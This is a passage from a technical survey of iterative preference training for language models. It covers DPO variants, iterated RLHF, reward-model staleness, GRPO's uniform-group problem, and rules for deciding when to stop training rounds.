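where $z^*$ is the target margin and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. If the margin is above the target, $\beta$ falls, which lowers the margin and raises the weight. Suppose the target is 0.4, which corresponds to a weight of 0.40, and $\beta$ is 0.01. If $m$ is 60, the margin is 0.6 and the weight is 0.35. With $\eta=0.1$, the next $\beta$ is 2% lower, and if $m$ stayed at 60, $\beta$ would settle at 0.0067. The adjustment starts only once the weight has fallen to a threshold. Qu and colleagues show that it is stable near the target if $\eta z^*$ is between 0 and 2. With a target of 0.4, it began to fluctuate widely at $\eta=5$ and failed to hold the target at $\eta=8$, as the formula predicts.

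In a single round on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% with LSC-DPO and 19.2% with DPO, while Qwen3 8B reached 22.1% and 17.2%, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points. Schedules that moved $\beta$ between the same start and end values without reacting to the margin reached only 19.1% to 20.3% with Llama. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning were about the same with LSC-DPO as with DPO. The initial $\beta$ made a bigger difference than the controller, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut DPO's win rate to 8.7% and LSC-DPO's to 19.1%.

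A higher weight was not always better.

| Target weight | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.43 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.41 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.38 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.33 | 19.5% | 13.7% |

At a target of 0.45, Llama ended below the 6.8% it had scored before preference training. A likely reason is that $\beta$ has to keep falling to hold the weight that high, which removes most of the reference model's restraint on Llama.

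Because $\beta$ multiplies the whole step, the average gradient after the controller began adjusting it was smaller than in ordinary DPO, at 73 compared with 90. The adjustment also changes the balance between pairs. For two pairs with log-ratio differences of 20 and 200, lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the weights from 0.45 and 0.12 to 0.48 and 0.27. Pairs that the policy has already learned therefore keep more of their influence. Qu and colleagues did not test the method over successive rounds, where resetting the reference model would return every weight to one half anyway.

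### Why reweighting cannot add information

Weights can also be high on the wrong pairs. In an example from *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), the policy assigns the correct order a probability of 50% in a pair with a large reward gap and 8% in a pair with a negligible one. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the near-tie counts for almost twice as much. To correct this, the paper multiplies each pair's loss by a function of its reward gap, which acts as a softer form of filtering.

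Reweighting pairs can help by giving less weight to unreliable labels, but it can't make a label more reliable. Multiplying a near-tie's weight by ten makes both its average push and the random variation ten times as large, so it takes just as many pairs to distinguish the push from the variation. If the labels are no better than chance, the average push is zero at any weight. If neither bread answer mentions the freezer, the policy can't learn from that pair whether mentioning it is better, whatever weight the pair has.

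### AIPO's changed margin

In 2024, Shen and colleagues looked for a fault in the loss itself. They compared pairs written by Mistral 7B Instruct with the UltraFeedback pairs, which come from other models. The two responses in a self-written pair had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback. The typical probability per token under the model was 76% for both self-written responses, but 32% for UltraFeedback's chosen responses and 15% for its rejected ones.

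Training on self-written pairs with the same judge raised the length-controlled win rate from 20.8% to 23.7%, but it also lengthened the average answer from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and more rounds made answers longer still. Shen and colleagues suspect that training the model to separate two similar, highly probable responses produces gradients that are too large, and that the model ends up learning to write longer answers. They did not rule out the simpler explanation that the judge prefers long answers.

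Their loss, AIPO, changes the margin. Let $s$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's implicit margin is $\beta(s-s_{\text{ref}})$. AIPO uses

$$\beta\,\big[s-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big], \qquad \alpha>0.$$

At the start of a round after a reset, $s$ equals $s_{\text{ref}}$, so the margin is $-\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}}$ instead of zero. If $\alpha\beta$ is 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.62 when $s_{\text{ref}}$ is 10 (the model favors the chosen response) and 0.38 when it is $-10$ (the model favors the rejected one). AIPO therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model and the judge agree. This protects against some wrong labels, but it also reduces the weight of pairs that would correct the model's mistakes.

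The change also favours short responses, because a long response usually has a lower total log-probability. Pairs with a shorter chosen response therefore tend to get more weight, much as they do under an explicit length penalty. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%. SPPO, another method that trains in rounds, reached 38.8% with answers of similar length. On Arena-Hard, AIPO scored 33.8% and SPPO 34.0%, even though Shen and colleagues had picked AIPO's best round by its Arena-Hard score.

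### Adding a likelihood term

The changed margin alone lowered the probability of both responses, so Shen and colleagues added a term that rewards the probability of the chosen one. They took it from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, whose loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The second part, the likelihood term, is the usual fine-tuning loss averaged over the tokens of the chosen response. It counteracts likelihood displacement, and its coefficient does not shrink as the margin grows. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a response of 200 tokens, the DPO part's gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.05 at zero margin, ten times the likelihood term's 0.005. At a margin of 4, the DPO part's gradient has fallen to 0.0018, less than the likelihood term's.

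Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K using DPO with an added loss term, pairing correct solutions with wrong ones and resetting the reference model each round. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%, and fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone 65.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one round with the added term raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.7%, while plain DPO left it at 12.4%.

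Shen and colleagues, in contrast, found that adding the term to plain DPO made little difference to general chat. This may be because a correct solution to a mathematics problem is worth imitating, whereas the best of several similar chat answers may be little better than what the policy would write anyway. In the MixDPO experiments, fine-tuning on every chosen response gave poor results, which fits this explanation.

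The term did not solve the shortage of informative pairs. Gains fell from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three, with the same set of about 7,500 problems each time. For the last two rounds, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to try to get enough wrong solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the number of pairs dropped from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong.

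### Dividing the pairs between rounds

For a given number of pairs, several rounds are usually better than one. Pang and colleagues reached 78.0% accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds, compared with 74.8% when they used twice as many pairs in a single round. Shen and colleagues kept the total constant and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak and steadier training, though going below 20,000 pairs per round added little. It is less clear whether early rounds should get more of the annotation budget, since the differences in Yang and colleagues' comparison were close to sampling error.

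Some developers also change the kind of pair from round to round. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for large quality gaps first and smaller ones later, because a policy that already separates easy pairs needs subtler ones to keep learning. Their method needs no judge. They instruct the model to write a chosen response worth 10 out of 10 and a rejected response worth 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third.

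| Score requested for the rejected response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| 3 in every round | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |

These are length-controlled win rates for Mistral 7B. The final difference of 2.2 points is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. Xu and colleagues also don't report a run with a score of 7 throughout or one with the order reversed, so the gain could come from smaller gaps in general rather than from the schedule.

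Later evidence gives the schedule little support. Going from easy to hard made little difference when Gao and colleagues ordered pairs this way or when Xiao and colleagues ordered prompts. Deng and colleagues selected pairs with large margins, and Wang and colleagues used anchored rejection, which widens the gap. Both methods helped more in the third round than in the first. None of these experiments repeats Xu and colleagues' set-up, but they suggest that developers should not narrow the reward gap on purpose, especially as it tends to narrow by itself. If later pairs need to be subtler, it is safer to make the two responses more alike in other respects while keeping a minimum reward gap.

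### When to stop

More rounds eventually do more harm than good, and this can be missed if only one benchmark is used. Liu and colleagues' length-penalised loop, for example, kept improving on AlpacaEval 2 but ended up worse at mathematics. Qu and colleagues retested eight published versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different preference method, on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All eight scored below the fine-tuned model they had started from. The DPO version scored 16.3%, compared with 26.4% for the starting model. Preference training had appeared to help on AlpacaEval 2.

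A workable rule is to accept a round only if it meets two conditions. First, on held-out prompts, a judge that had no part in building the pairs must prefer the new model to the last accepted one by more than the sampling error, after correcting for response length. Second, the new model's score on each test of general ability must be no more than a set amount, say two points, below the original model's. Comparing with the previous round instead would let a loss of 1.5 points pass every time, even as the losses added up. If only the second condition fails, the developers return to the last accepted model and train again with a stronger constraint to stay close to the original. If there is no clear gain in quality, they stop, unless they can find a fixable cause in the quantities logged each round, such as a saturated judge.

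The following log is invented. Its win rates are measured on 1,000 held-out prompts, which gives a 95% margin of error of about three points. Its mathematics test has 5,000 questions, and the original model scored 72.0% on it.

| Round | Starting point and reference model | Win rate against last accepted model | Mathematics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original model for both | 61% | 72.3% | Accept |
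| 2 | Round 1 model for both | 56% | 71.1% | Accept |
| 3 | Round 2 model for both | 54% | 68.8% | Reject and return to round 2 |
| 4 | Round 2 model, with an equal blend of it and the original as reference | 51% | 71.0% | Stop and keep round 2 |

The developers would have accepted round 3 on held-out quality alone, but its mathematics score is 3.2 points below the original, which changes the decision. The tighter reference in round 4 avoids most of that loss, but the win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 54%, so there may be a real gain of a point or two that the test can't detect. Testing on 4,000 prompts would halve the margin of error, but this is worth doing only if so small a gain would justify another round.

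## Keeping comparisons informative in reinforcement learning from a reward model

In DPO, the policy learns directly from preference pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the pairs train a reward model and the policy learns from its scores. The reward model may fail to rank the better responses that an improved policy writes. Even an accurate reward model may score all the responses to a prompt so similarly that the policy learns almost nothing from them.

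### Fresh comparisons for the reward model

Anthropic ran into the first problem with its early assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The team left out comparisons where the worker's preference was the weakest possible, which would have removed many near-ties.

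The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on the helpfulness data was well calibrated overall, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the difference in scores. But its accuracy fell when both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose. Bai and colleagues say this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

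To see how this affects the policy, the team trained separate reward models on two halves of the data, then used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the training reward model.

The remedy was "iterated online RLHF". Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies, and the team added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture. It repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, the team kept several versions in use at once.

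The newest comparisons were still the hardest for the final reward model, which agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the initial model and 67% of those from the trained policies. If we again take agreement as the chance that a label is correct, one older pair provides about as much information as two newer ones.

Even so, the newer data produced a better policy. In one test, the team trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the initial model. The second's were split evenly among the initial model, earlier trained policies, and a system that showed workers the highest-scoring of several responses. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, which had higher Elo ratings (on this chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons). The amount of data can't explain the gain, but the test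 doesn't show how much came from the earlier policies and how much from the highest-scoring responses.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta's work on its social chat model, CharacterFlywheel, shows that a reward model can do badly on later data. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the comparisons collected by then, and tested them on every batch. Annotators judged the last response of a finished conversation in static chats and talked to the model themselves in interactive chats.

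| Type of comparison | Accuracy on later, unseen batches | Accuracy on the newest batch, after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Static chats | 55.5–61.9% | 72.1–74.2% |
| Interactive chats | 50.0–54.6% | 60.8–66.9% |

Accuracy on unseen batches was mostly between 55% and 60% for static batches and close to chance for interactive ones. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch but changed it little on the old ones. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch has its own patterns of preference. Memorisation would produce much the same results if the test pairs overlapped with the training pairs.

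Some of the low accuracy also comes from noisy labels. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Accuracy measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair stayed between 59% and 60%. A developer who tests only on single labels could miss an improvement in the reward model.

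With regular retraining, the policy mostly kept improving. Version 11 raised engagement breadth (how regularly people used the model) by 4.5% and depth (how much they used it when they did) by 18.2%. Version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. But version 12 left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, even though its win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% under the reward model trained on user conversations. Under a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again in later versions, but the evidence for the 65% limit is mainly this one failure.

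Using prompts from recent conversations also helped. In a chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier messages, so old conversations contain text that the current model wouldn't write. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

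### How GRPO learns from a group

The second loss occurs when the policy learns from the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common method for this step. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

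Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If five are correct, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = 0.77, and each wrong one gets −1.29. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the answers.

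Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the update. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, $\bar g_+$ is the average gradient of the correct answers' log-probabilities and $\bar g_-$ that of the wrong ones', the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-).$$

The first factor is the group's standard deviation, so dividing by it in the advantage does not remove it from the update.

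| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Size factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is uniform, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. As the success rate rises toward 100%, fewer groups therefore provide a training signal, much as Llama 2's annotators saw more near-ties as the model improved. Using solve rates for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

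Uniform groups may be a bigger problem when there are few prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts but did learn from 1,000. With 30, training would have returned to each prompt about 80 times. Many groups could plausibly have become uniform over that many repeats, which would explain the failure, but the paper does not report how many did.

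### Replacing uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong and draws more prompts until the batch is full of ones with mixed results. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, with 16 answers per problem. The share of problems with all answers correct kept rising during training, so ordinary batches contained fewer and fewer useful prompts. Adding dynamic sampling after several other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change.

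The extra sampling did not slow training much in that experiment, because the model needed fewer steps. Other teams have found it less worthwhile. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of groups were uniform. Dynamic sampling removed them all and slightly improved the results, but it required about 1.87 times as many responses and 39.5% more time per pass over the data, so the team went back to GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight added overhead without reliably improving performance.

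Sampling the same prompt until it gives both a right and a wrong answer can cost even more. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of answers as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1,$$

which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% or 90%, and 100 at 99%.

Discarding groups also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that a fixed group size removes most of the hardest and easiest prompts, and instead varies the number of samples by prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling also strengthens the push against wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. At a success rate of 5%, about 70% of wrong answers in groups of eight fall in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Removing those groups makes the average advantage of the remaining wrong answers about 3.3 times as large, while the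 average for correct answers hardly changes. But advantages sum to zero within every group, with or without filtering, so it's unclear how much this asymmetry harms training.

A recent successor predicts which prompts will be useful before drawing the samples. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, note that two prompts with the same success rate now can diverge later, with one still giving mixed groups and the other giving only correct responses. Their method, Aperture, measures the success rate on every prompt before and after briefly training the model on a small subset of prompts, and uses both rates to estimate which prompts will give mixed groups later. On mathematical and logical reasoning, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had more mixed groups and higher accuracy with Aperture than with uniformly sampled prompts. *LEEPS* (2026) also aims to choose such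 prompts, but without generating extra responses.

### Learning from uniform groups

Other methods keep the uniform groups and find another source of contrast. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes ranking the answers in an all-wrong group by the model's internal representations. Before training, the reference model answers the training problems, and a program marks the answers right or wrong. The method then looks for a pattern in the model's representations that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. During training, a wrong answer gets a higher advantage if its representation is closer to that of right answers.

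This gives a gradient on problems where GRPO would otherwise have none, but the ranking's accuracy depends on the pattern's. The pattern comes from the model before training, so it may become less accurate as the policy changes, and the policy could learn to imitate it without getting closer to a correct answer.

When all of the policy's answers to a problem are wrong, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) fine-tunes the policy on a correct answer from a stronger teacher model. Like taking chosen responses from a stronger model in DPO, this requires a teacher that can solve problems the policy can't. *CAST* (2026) describes a variant of another teacher-based method. The variant assigns fixed advantages to all-correct and all-wrong groups so that they still affect training.

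Finding a contrast in all-wrong groups helps with prompts that are too hard. In later rounds of general alignment, groups of uniformly good responses are the more common problem, and they require a reward that can distinguish between the responses. Uniform groups can also be useful without added contrast. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when training passes over the same samples several times, all-wrong groups can pull the policy back towards the version that generated them. This happens with the paper's own method and with a form of GRPO that has a KL penalty for moving away from that version.

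### Low reward variance under an accurate reward model

A reward model that gives continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, but its scores can still be too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among the policy's responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses, so it falls as the scores get closer.

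They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

however accurately the reward model ranks responses. If every gap shrinks tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and this minimum time becomes 4.6 times as long. The reason is that low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly as training proceeds. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

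To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained other reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs written by the policy itself, and put all the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
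|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the reward model that ranked responses correctly but gave them similar scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with one of the trained reward models worked better than training with the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and could start to fall, as the policy exploited their errors.

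High variance is therefore useful only if the scores are reasonably accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to give the best true reward. Variance also depends on the policy, and the best reward model differed from one policy to another. So a reward model that worked in an early round may need replacing even if its benchmark accuracy hasn't changed. The table suggests that fresh pairs help by raising both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's responses. Taking half of the pairs from the policy gave most of that benefit with almost no loss on UltraFeedback.

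Developers can also use score variance to choose prompts. Nie and colleagues first tried to find hard prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, but this over-represented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because long conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty. Ranking UltraFeedback prompts by average reward, discussed earlier, may have the same weakness. They then switched to picking the prompts whose responses varied most in score, a measure that only compares responses to the same prompt.

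### What a group keeps that a pair discards

GRPO and DPO are closely related. For a group of one correct and one wrong answer, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an update of $\tfrac12(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$. At zero margin, DPO gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the same difference. Both methods learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so neither can learn when those responses are equally good.

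They differ in how they use the scores. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to the bread question.

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 | −1.73 |
| Role in a best-against-worst DPO pair | chosen | unused | unused | rejected |

GRPO treats A, B and C as about equally good and pushes mainly against D. DPO trained on the pair A and D ignores B and C. If the developers paired A with B instead, DPO would initially give that pair the same weight and push against B, even though B is almost as good as A.

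Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better in their user trial because it uses every response's score. Starting from the same model and data, GRPO produced 1.52% more engagement breadth than online DPO. The trial result covers one product and one measure, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general.

GRPO discards the overall scale of the differences between scores. If the four responses' scores were ten times closer together, ranging from 7.46 to 8.0, dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the gap between the scores, so GRPO uses only their order, as DPO does. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, would make the advantages ten times smaller in the closer group. It therefore gives near-ties little influence, but it learns slowly when the scores within most groups are close, as Razin and colleagues'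 theorem predicts.

Neither choice makes the scores more reliable. If the reward model's typical error is 0.3 points, the ranking of the original group's best and worst responses is reliable, but much of the variation in the closer group could be error. With the division, GRPO would train on that error as strongly as on real differences in quality. Developers can guard against this by measuring how much two independently trained reward models disagree on the policy's current responses, and dropping groups whose spread is no larger than that disagreement. If that removes most groups, developers need to collect new comparisons for the reward model or give the policy harder prompts.
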